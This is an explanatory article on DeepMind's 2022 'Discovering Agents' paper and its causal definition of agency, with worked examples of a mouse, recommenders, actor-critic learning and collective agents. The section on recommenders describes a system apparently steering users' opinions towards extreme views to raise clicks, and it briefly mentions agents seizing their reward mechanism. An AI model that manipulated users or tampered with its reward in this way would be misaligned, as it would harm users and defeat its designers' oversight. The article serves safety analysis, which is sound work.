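# "Discovering Agents": DeepMind's causal definition of agency

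## Causal diagrams of decisions before 2022, and the question they left open

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, August 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from the information it has, if its actions affected the world differently. Four of the six researchers who wrote the paper were at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the other two were at Oxford and Imperial College London. The paper presents this as the first formal causal definition of agents. To test a system against it, researchers run experiments on the system, record what responds to what, and work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

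Starting in 2019, Tom Everitt, one of the six people who wrote "Discovering Agents", and various co-authors drew causal diagrams of machine-learning systems to predict what those systems would try to influence. The predictions held only if someone had first correctly marked which parts of the system were making decisions. Nobody had a procedure for doing this, and the paper's definition of agency grew out of that problem.

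### Structural causal models and game graphs

A structural causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it, is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and a random noise term. The noise terms are the only source of chance in the model, so fixing them determines every other value. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

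*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a university lecture as its running example. Putting the lecture online affects students' test performance both directly and through its effect on attendance. In a fuller version, attendance also depends on how many students are ill and how many graduate students are in the class.

Because the model contains functions and not just correlations, it can be used to work out what follows from changing a variable, as opposed to observing it. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. For example, a half-empty lecture hall is some evidence that flu is going round, but not if someone half-emptied it by locking a door. The model reproduces this difference because, under the intervention, attendance no longer depends on its usual causes, while test performance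 still depends on attendance. A soft intervention replaces the variable's function with a different function instead of a constant, so attendance might still depend on whether the lecture is online, but more weakly than before.

A game graph adds choice to the model by dividing the nodes into three kinds. Chance nodes (circles) keep their functions, while decision nodes (squares) have none. Utility nodes (diamonds) are quantities that an agent wants to be large. Each decision or utility node belongs to an agent, shown by its colour. Dotted arrows into a decision node represent what the agent knows when it decides. A game graph with one agent is a causal influence diagram.

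In the lecture diagram, the decision whether to go online is a square, test performance is a diamond, and the other variables are circles. Dotted lines run into the decision from the number of graduate students and the reviews of a recent paper of theirs, because the lecturer knows both before choosing. Illness has no such line, since nobody can know in advance who will be ill. A policy is a function from graduate numbers and paper reviews to a choice, and it can include randomness. Once a policy is specified for the decision, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model again, from which one can calculate expected test performance. The optimal policy is the one that maximizes it. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others, so the modeller needs a concept from game theory such as a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy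 alone.

An intervention on a game graph can happen before or after the agent chooses its policy. If the university announces in August that it will block recordings, the lecturer can plan around that, but if the recording fails on the day, the lecturer's policy is already fixed, even if it no longer suits the situation. Kenton and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. Their definition of an agent uses pre-policy interventions, which the agent knows about when it chooses its policy.

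### Reading incentives off a diagram

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked which nodes in a diagram an agent might have an incentive to observe, and which to control. They could answer both questions from the graph alone, and meant the answers as a guide to what needs protecting. For example, a designer might want to prevent a classifier of job applications from using the applicant's ethnicity, or a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from a reward signal) from taking over the mechanism that issues its reward. The analysis requires no knowledge of the system's code, but it assumes, as Carey and colleagues put it, that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

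Under the 2019 definition, an agent had a control incentive on a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. This was too broad, because a chess program would always have a control incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Carey and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition to variables that the agent can influence through its own decision and that affect its utility. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and co-authors call this an instrumental control incentive.

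The exact definition compares two expected utilities. Take an optimal policy and some situation *o* that the agent might really observe. One quantity is simply the utility the agent can expect there. For the other, leave everything as it is except the variable *X*, and give *X* the value *X*(*d*) that it would have had under some alternative decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *o* and some *d* make the two differ:

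E[ *U* | *o*, with *X* held at *X*(*d*) ] ≠ E[ *U* | *o* ]

Suppose the lecturer's best choice is to stay in the hall. If the lecture stays there but attendance is set to what it would have been online, test performance will probably change, so the lecturer has the incentive on attendance. The lecturer would like fewer students to be ill, but has no such incentive on illness. The decision doesn't affect the number of ill students, so holding that number at *X*(*d*) changes nothing. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same comparison by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one acting on the world only through *X* and the other through everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

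In practice nobody has to calculate this, because Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision is compatible with such an incentive on *X* exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to *X* and on to a utility node. One such chain is lecture online → attendance → test performance. Illness doesn't meet the condition because, although a chain leads from it to the utility, none leads to it from the decision. The paper reviews don't meet it either, because they are upstream of the decision.

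A path means only that the diagram is compatible with the incentive, since some choice of functions and noise that fits the diagram produces the incentive but another may not. Without a path, no choice of functions produces it, so finding no path is the stronger result. It is also the result a safety analyst hopes for. The analyst can draw the training set-up, check that no path runs through the users' opinions, and conclude that the system has no incentive to shift them.

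### Marking the decisions by hand

All of this assumes that the modeller has put the squares and diamonds in the right places. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the causal model with little justification.

Drawing the lecture diagram already requires a judgement about which variables are decisions. Attendance is a circle, yet students decide whether to turn up, and would presumably decide differently if the test covered only the slides. If a modeller makes attendance the square and the lecturer's choice a circle, keeping the same arrows among lecture, attendance and test, the path test starts from attendance. The analysis then no longer treats the lecturer as an agent and cannot show that anyone is steering attendance, even though the lecturer chooses the format with attendance in mind. If both are squares, the diagram has two agents, and the single-decision test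 is less well justified. A modeller can still apply it by treating everyone else's policy as fixed, but Everitt and colleagues point out that those policies adapt.

Such mistakes occurred in real analyses. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately described an apparently reasonable diagram of a standard two-part reinforcement learning design, in which one part was not marked as an agent. The diagram implied that the system was not trying to influence its reward, when in any ordinary sense it was. *Agent Incentives* finds no problem with one content recommender, but Kenton and colleagues later showed that this conclusion depends on a fact about training that the diagram does not specify.

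Everitt and colleagues argue that most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model of the world, so abandoning diagrams was unattractive. When Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) announced "Discovering Agents" in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, they posed the remaining question of how anyone knows that such a diagram accurately models a training set-up.

### Earlier accounts of agency

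An answer needs a criterion for when a node should be drawn as a square. Many accounts of agency already existed, and Kenton and colleagues compare theirs with several.

Decision theory, game theory and economics share the simplest definition of an agent, as something that selects a policy to optimise an objective. "Discovering Agents" (2022) agrees with this definition. But an economist's model starts from a list of players and what each wants, which is the information a modeller lacks when trying to identify the agents in a system.

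Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a thing counts as an agent if its behaviour makes good sense when we treat it as rational, with beliefs and desires. Researchers in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control associated with Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby, looked for behaviour that adapts to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues say their proposal can be read as an alternative to these two ideas or an elaboration of them, depending on how one interprets the originals. In an AI Alignment Forum post also titled *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton (2022) says outright that the work builds on Dennett. It takes from him the idea that an agent's outputs depend on its reasons. If they do, changing the reasons should change the outputs, which an experimenter can check.

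One of the closest earlier accounts to that in "Discovering Agents", though the strangest-sounding, is Scott Garrabrant's in *Saving Time* (2021), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Garrabrant's shortest definition equates agency with time travel, because agents let later events shape earlier ones. An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and picks an action because of them, so in a sense the consequence causes the action that precedes it. Garrabrant suggests resolving this loop by distinguishing an abstract model of the consequences, which comes before the action, from the physical consequences, which come after it. Kenton and colleagues see a close match with their own diagrams, in which arrows run backwards in time, from how outcomes come about to the agent's policy.

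In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint deliberately defines optimisation without identifying an agent. For Flint, an optimising system is a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, since it still ends up at the bottom if nudged. A tree qualifies strongly, since it grows again after being cut at the trunk. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, though it keeps the water in, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of the tree is doing the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

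This is little help to somebody labelling a diagram, because the label has to go on a particular node. Flint also describes a property called retargetability, which a system has if a microscopic change can send it towards a different target. Changing a few memory registers will redirect a robot, but no microscopic change will redirect the ball. Kenton and colleagues considered this property but could not see how to use it to find decision nodes, since intervening on almost any node of a causal graph changes the distribution of outcomes.

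The only earlier account on the list with a worked-out formula is that of Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They turn Dennett's idea into a contest between two descriptions of the same behaviour. Described as a device, a system is a rule from inputs to outputs. Described as an agent, it is a goal, together with the assumption that the system pursues the goal nearly optimally in its environment. In the idealised version simpler rules and simpler goals get more weight. Each side starts with probability one half, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

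P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / ( *M*(agent) + *M*(device) )

Here *M* is the probability of the system's actual outputs under each description, averaged over all of that description's rules or goals. The method classifies a falling stone as a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo looks more like an agent, because a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues also tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons, and found that the device description fitted some paths better and the agent description fitted others better.

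One of Kenton and colleagues' two objections is that describing a system by its goals can compress its behaviour only if that behaviour takes long enough to describe. A lecturer's single choice between "online" and "in the hall" takes one bit to write down, and no statement of the lecturer's goals will be shorter than that. Compression was possible in the grid experiment, which had about 10^14 possible device rules and only four possible goals, but many of the diagrams that people analyse for safety have one decision with a handful of options.

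The other complaint is that the method looks only at what a system actually does, so it may count things that are optimal by accident as agents. The example given is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so could not do better at reducing the flow of water. The 2018 formula might not classify this rock as an agent, because "it stays where it is" is also a very short device description. The complaint is probably stronger for accidental optima whose mechanics are complicated. Still, the formula gives two systems with the same record the same score, even if only one of them would have behaved differently in other circumstances.

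A rock can be the optimal size for blocking a pipe, and a firm's price can be optimal for maximising profit. The firm would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were widened.

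## The 2022 definition and the procedure for finding agents

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference between the firm and the rock. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. The causal influence diagram is a chain, choice → position → cheese, with the choice drawn as a square, the position as a circle and getting the cheese as a diamond.

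A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten (*q* = 0.1), the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. Left is also the better choice if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both changes happen, right is better again.

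| *p* (goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In general, going right beats going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If *p* or *q* is exactly one half, the mouse has no reason to prefer either direction.

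This switch of policy is the mark of agency, and a clockwork mouse that always rolled right would not make it.

### Adding the policy to the graph

An ordinary causal diagram cannot show the switch because *p*, *q* and the mouse's policy are not variables in it. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable is the iciness of the floor (*p*) for the mouse's position, the cheese distribution (*q*) for getting the cheese, and the policy for the mouse's choice. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable, with an arrow from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable and further arrows between mechanism variables. In the mouse's graph, arrows run to the policy from both the iciness and the cheese distribution.

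Arrows among mechanisms are unusual because causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for instance, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. A policy breaks this assumption because it depends on how the rest of the world works. Arrows among mechanisms can also form loops, as when two players each choose a policy in response to the other's. Kenton and colleagues allow these loops, but not loops among the object-level variables.

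The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is easier to understand over many rounds. In a single round it would seem to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it finds out where the cheese is. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares again and again, and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, such as putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten from now on, so the mouse can learn about it and adapt. An intervention on an object-level variable happens in one round, after the mouse has finished learning. For example, the experimenter might pick the mouse up and put it on the left-hand square. The mouse had no warning, so its policy stays the same. To measure the policy, the experimenter watches a large number of rounds (strictly, an infinite number) after the learning has settled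 down.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) treat games in the same way in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Pre-policy interventions act on mechanisms, and post-policy interventions act on object-level variables. All this assumes that variables are already divided into these two kinds, an assumption that critics of the definition later disputed.

### Goals and means

The mouse's policy responds to the iciness as well as to the cheese distribution, but the mouse wants the cheese and has no interest in standing on a particular square. Something has to separate the goal from the means. Kenton and colleagues do this by marking some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions:

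1. The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* after the experimenter has cut *W* off from everything it directly affects.
2. The mechanism of *V* no longer responds to the mechanism of *W* once the experimenter has cut *V* off from everything it directly affects.

To cut a variable off, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it affects so that those variables no longer depend on their causes. The experimenter has to change the mechanisms themselves, in every round, because any agent present needs to know about the change.

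The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. The experimenter can cut off the effects of the mouse's choice by carrying the mouse to a square picked by coin toss, regardless of what it chose. The mouse then has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves, so its policy stops responding to the cheese distribution.

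The arrow from the iciness to the policy is not terminal, because the mouse adapts to the ice only when its position affects its chance of cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse gains nothing by being on one side or the other and stops adapting to the ice. So the cheese is a utility and the position is not.

Cutting off the decision from its effects rules out responses that don't depend on those effects. Suppose the mouse is a steel toy, and the machine that dispenses the cheese contains a magnet and stands on whichever side gets cheese more often. The toy veers towards the magnet, so its direction responds to the cheese distribution just as a real mouse's would. But it would still veer that way if the experimenter always carried it to a random square afterwards. Its response doesn't depend on what its direction brings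 about, so its direction is not a decision. The paper's informal wording of this condition reads as if the response should persist even when the decision is cut off. Roman Leventov called the sentence confusing in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Kenton and colleagues' announcement, and noted that the formal definition states the condition properly.

### From experiments to a game graph

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised causal graph from experiments. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. If it changes under at least one setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the varied variable to the other. Holding everything else fixed ensures that the arrow is direct. For example, with the mouse's position fixed, changing its choice makes no difference to whether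 it gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from choice to cheese. The method also works in graphs with loops.

The mouse example has six variables, which form thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs have arrows: choice → position, position → cheese, one from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable, and one from each of the other two mechanisms to the policy. The experimenter has to try more than one setting of the other variables. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese distribution, so testing only that setting would miss the arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy.

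If the result is not a mechanised graph, perhaps because some object-level variable has no mechanism, the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise it applies the two conditions to each arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal edges.

When a reader of the forum post asked how much computation the procedure needs, Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows that way, but the published procedure may also have to go through every combination of values of the variables held fixed. With twenty yes-or-no variables, that is 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations for each pair. Faster methods exist, though they usually need more assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as theoretical and not something to apply in practice. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt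 worked on both that paper and the 2022 one. In the discussion under the 2022 announcement, Everitt wrote that the main value of the experiment is that someone could run it in principle, which grounds thinking about agents even if nobody runs it.

Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph without further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*, the algorithm marks *V* as a decision and *W* as a utility. Every other variable is a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent and get the same colour. The algorithm then drops the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows.

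For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from the cheese distribution to the policy. The choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, both belong to one agent, and the position is a chance node. Experiments now support the diagram that a modeller would have drawn by hand. Formally, an agent is a group of decisions and utilities joined by terminal edges. A system with no terminal edges therefore contains no agents, and Algorithm 2 returns an ordinary causal graph.

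Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph. It gives every node a mechanism and draws an arrow into each policy from every other mechanism that affects which policy is best. The arrow is terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's own utilities and the decision affects that utility by a route that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities. Under the assumptions listed below, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph can lose information, because a game graph can't record that a chance node's mechanism responds to something.

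### The assumptions and the guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities form a single connected group through the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and no two agents' groups are connected.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it might face, given the policies of the others.
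3. An agent choosing among equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

"Discovering Agents" proves in Theorem 1 that if a system satisfies all five conditions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns exactly the true game graph, with the correct arrows, decisions, utilities and division into agents.

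The mouse example illustrates the proof that the procedure finds every decision. By assumption 5, the experimenter can remove the ice and make only the right-hand square yield cheese. By assumption 2, the mouse then goes right. If the experimenter reverses the rule, the mouse goes left, so there is an arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy. If the experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects, every policy is equally good and, by assumption 3, the mouse sticks to one of them. The arrow is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 marks the choice as a decision.

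The proof that the procedure finds *only* decisions is much shorter, because assumption 4 is almost the same claim. The theorem also starts from a game whose decision variables are already specified and shows that the procedure recovers them, so it gives weaker support for the definition in cases where people disagree about whether something is a decision.

Few real animals or learning systems satisfy Assumption 2. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, claims exact criteria only for ideal game-theoretic players. For other systems, it says that if one mechanism adapts to another, the first *may* belong to a decision and the second to a utility.

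Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will still find a decision. The model must include the utility, or some variable through which the decision affects it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change the mechanisms in a way that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. A mouse that learned slowly and made mistakes could meet these conditions if moving the cheese eventually changed what it did. But under these weaker conditions, the procedure might also identify some variables as decisions when they are not.

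The abstract of the 2022 paper describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, but mentions none of these restrictions. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions" to the sentence about the algorithm. A conference reprinted that abstract as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*. The variables matter as well as the assumptions, because adding or removing one can change which of the others count as decisions.

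### Two agents merged and one agent missed

Kenton and colleagues regard assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five, and give two examples of what happens when it fails.

One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human. Both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. Each makes two decisions, the robot observes the human's actions, and all four decisions affect a single shared utility. Kenton and colleagues think Algorithm 1 draws the right mechanised graph for this game. But terminal edges run from the utility to all four policies, so Algorithm 2 gives all four decisions the same colour and returns a single agent.

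Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on memory might separate the two, but they leave this for future work. If one agent made all four decisions and remembered what it had known earlier, there would be no loops among its policies. The assistance game does have loops, because what the robot should infer from the human's behaviour depends on the human's policy, and the human's best policy depends on what the robot will infer. The condition would presumably also split a single agent with a bad memory into several.

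Merging the human and the robot may not be a mistake, since they want the same thing. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as one agent if a simpler model, with a single rational decision-maker in place of the group, still correctly predicts what happens under interventions. Sharing a utility is not enough to meet this standard. Suppose two people both receive 2 if they both go left, 1 if they both go right and nothing if they split up. If each expects the other to go right, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck with 1. A single agent choosing for both would take the 2. Jørgensen and colleagues show that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on which notion of rationality its members follow, so a rule based only on shared utility will sometimes give the wrong answer.

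The same colouring rule would also merge opponents. If a model of a chess game records only the result, both players' policies respond to how the result comes about, and Algorithm 2 will treat White and Black as one agent. Adding separate variables for "White wins" and "Black wins" doesn't properly fix this, because the two outcomes logically exclude each other, and a causal model needs variables that an experimenter can set separately. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one agent wants to maximise the number of bicycles in the world and another wants to minimise it. They avoid the difficulty by treating a utility as a function of the variables in the graph instead of as a node.

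In the other example, the procedure misses an agent. The first agent's decision affects only the second's utility, while the second's decision affects the utilities of both. A tax inspector who cares only about how much income people declare is in roughly the first agent's position. An audit cannot change what a return declares, because the taxpayer has already filled it in. But taxpayers adapt to a known policy of frequent audits, so the inspector's policy affects the income declared by changing the taxpayer's policy.

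Algorithm 1 holds the taxpayer's policy fixed while it tests the inspector's. The inspector then can't affect the income declared, so it has no reason to respond to changes in how that income comes about. As a result, Algorithm 2 marks both the audit and the inspector's utility as chance nodes. Kenton and colleagues again think the mechanised graph is accurate, because it shows the inspector's policy influencing the taxpayer's. Assumptions 2 and 3 rule out agents that exploit this kind of influence, and "Discovering Agents" leaves open which agents learn to do so. An agent that relied entirely on deterrence or reputation could therefore go undetected. For a safety analyst, this is probably worse than counting two agents as one, because nothing in the resulting diagram shows that the agent is there.

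## How the choice of variables changes which agents are found

Even when all five assumptions hold, the agents the procedure finds depend on which variables the modeller chooses. A correct diagram can also mislead an analyst if it leaves out a relevant variable.

### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

A content recommender rewarded for each click may get more clicks by changing its users' opinions than by showing them what they already want. Users with extreme views are easier to predict, so posts that push people towards such views can raise the click rate. In the causal influence diagram, arrows lead from the posts to the user's later opinions and on to clicks, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

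*Agent Incentives* (2021) proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. The recommender therefore has no incentive to change opinions, and the paper concluded that the design was safe, provided that the model predicts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions.

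The caveat matters because engineers usually fit such models to records of past clicks, and the people in those records had been reading recommended posts. Suppose angry posts make readers angrier, and angrier readers click more. The records will then contain many clicks on angry posts, so the model will score those posts highly, and a recommender trained on the scores will recommend them. If reading angry posts had no effect on people, the records would differ, and so would the scores and the recommender's policy.

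In the mechanised causal graph, this is a path through three mechanism variables: how posts change opinions → how predicted clicks depend on the post and the user model → the recommender's policy. The policy adapts to how its posts influence people. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as the system influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

The game graph leaves out mechanisms, so it doesn't show the path. Algorithms 1 and 2 would return the diagram from the 2021 analysis, with the same decision and utility. The theorem about paths also still holds. The user's changed opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But this doesn't mean the system won't steer them.

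Kenton and colleagues admit that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and list six applications of the method that it affects. Tom Everitt co-wrote four of them. In another, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh valued the diagrams partly because they can show the "categorical absence" of an instrumental goal, which is the kind of finding now in doubt.

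Kenton and colleagues say the graphical method is reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. They think this assumption is often reasonable, since causal modellers commonly make a stronger one. It seems less reasonable for systems that get their reward from a model fitted to human behaviour, because that reward depends on how people respond.

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' announcement, Roman Leventov noted that the problematic arrow disappears if a fixed formula turns the user's preferences into predicted clicks. But engineers would still have to learn those preferences from data. If the recommender had already influenced the users who supplied the data, the dependence could return through the preference model.

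Kenton and colleagues think the 2021 analysis was probably meant to refer to a stricter procedure, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes in detail. The procedure treats the user's opinions as a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The designer scores a candidate post by the reward it would earn if the user's opinions had developed as they would have after some default post. The recommender therefore gains no reward by changing the user's opinions.

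This method has two difficulties. First, someone has to know how opinions would have developed under the default, and experiments alone cannot establish that beyond a single time step. Second, a recommender with no incentive to change opinions may still change them by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not make the system safe.

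### The actor and the critic

In the recommender case the labels were right. Paul Christiano's objection of 2019 concerned a diagram with a wrong label. The two-part design it modelled is called actor-critic learning. The critic gives every available action a score, which is its estimate of the reward that the action will bring. The actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. Each part has its own utility:

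actor: *Y* = *Q*(*A*)

critic: *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)²

Here *Q*(*A*) is the critic's score for the chosen action and *R* is the actual reward. The actor maximises the score and the critic minimises the squared error of its prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its utility.

In the diagram Christiano described, the critic's scores are the only decision and the action is a chance event. Arrows lead from action to state to reward to the critic's error. No arrow leads from the scores to the action, because the scores affect it only by shaping the actor's policy, which the diagram leaves out. So neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, and the path test wrongly implies that the critic has no incentive to influence them.

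The 2022 procedure shows that the diagram is wrong. If an experimenter keeps the critic's scores fixed but makes the actor's utility the negative of the score, the actor will change its policy, unless its action no longer affects anything. The action is therefore a decision. A similar experiment on the critic's utility shows that the scores are a decision too, and because the two utilities are separate, the procedure finds two agents. If the experimenter instead changes how actions affect the state, the critic adapts, but the actor adapts only when the critic's scores change.

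With two agents in the diagram, the single-agent path test no longer applies. Kenton and colleagues say that a replacement would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, but they don't develop one. They offer a coarse-grained diagram of the same system that leaves out the critic's scores and both utilities. This diagram is action → state → reward, with one agent whose utility is the reward. The path test then gives an incentive on both the state and the reward, as expected.

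"Discovering Agents" gave no argument that the coarse diagram was valid. Jørgensen and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is, using causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. The modeller first specifies how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The modeller can then predict an intervention's effect either by carrying it out in the detailed model and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. If both methods always give the same distribution of outcomes, the simple model is a valid abstraction. A *strong* abstraction also requires every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms to correspond to one in the detailed model.

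Their proof uses two actions, 0 and 1, and two states. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the chances of a reward in the two states, and *s*ₐ the chance that action *a* leads to state 1. The score that minimises the expected squared error is the expected reward:

*Q*(*a*) = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁

Suppose *r*₀ = 0.2, *r*₁ = 0.9, *s*₀ = 0.1 and *s*₁ = 0.7. The critic scores action 0 at 0.27 and action 1 at 0.69, so the actor takes action 1. The coarse model has no critic, but its single agent compares the same two expected rewards and also takes action 1. If someone swaps *r*₀ and *r*₁, the expected rewards become 0.83 and 0.41, and both models switch to action 0. The two models agree for all values of *r* and *s*, so the coarse model predicts the right action whenever someone changes the environment.

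The proof assumes that the critic scores both actions correctly. Minimising squared error doesn't guarantee this, because the error depends only on the action taken. Suppose the actor always takes action 0, and the critic correctly scores it at 0.27 but wrongly scores action 1 at zero. The critic can't reduce its expected error and the actor can't get a higher score, but a single agent maximising reward would take action 1. The coarse description therefore fits only if the critic has learned about actions the actor doesn't normally take, as it might if the actor explores during training.

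### Countries as agents

Leaving out detail can turn two agents into one, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it cannot create an agent where the detailed model has none. The coarse model must be a strong abstraction, and it must keep distinct all the different inputs received by the parts that make up the supposed agent. The mechanisms of those parts must also not respond to any other mechanism. The supposed agent then never changes its policy, so it is at most an agent in the trivial sense that anything maximises a utility that never varies.

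The condition on inputs is needed because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look as if it adapts. Suppose a shop's till always charges £1 for an apple and £2 for a pear, and a coarse model records only that a customer bought fruit. When the shop stocks more pears, pears make up more of its sales and the average charge for fruit goes up. In the coarse model, the pricing rule seems to respond to the stock even though the till's prices haven't changed.

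Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a model with collective agents predicts a group's behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. So citizens benefit from pollution at home up to a point and suffer from the world total. The interventions lowered people's *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, the outcome was a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens. In the coarse model, each country was one agent with a utility of the same form, and a neural network learned how an intervention on the citizens changed the countries' utilities.

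The researchers compared the coarse model's predictions with a baseline that ignored the interventions and always predicted the original level of pollution.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country picks the level of pollution that maximises its citizens' total utility. That total has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so countries are agents by construction, and the 95.0% result mostly shows that the network learned well. The median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave as if it had a utility of this form, but it came close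 to doing so.

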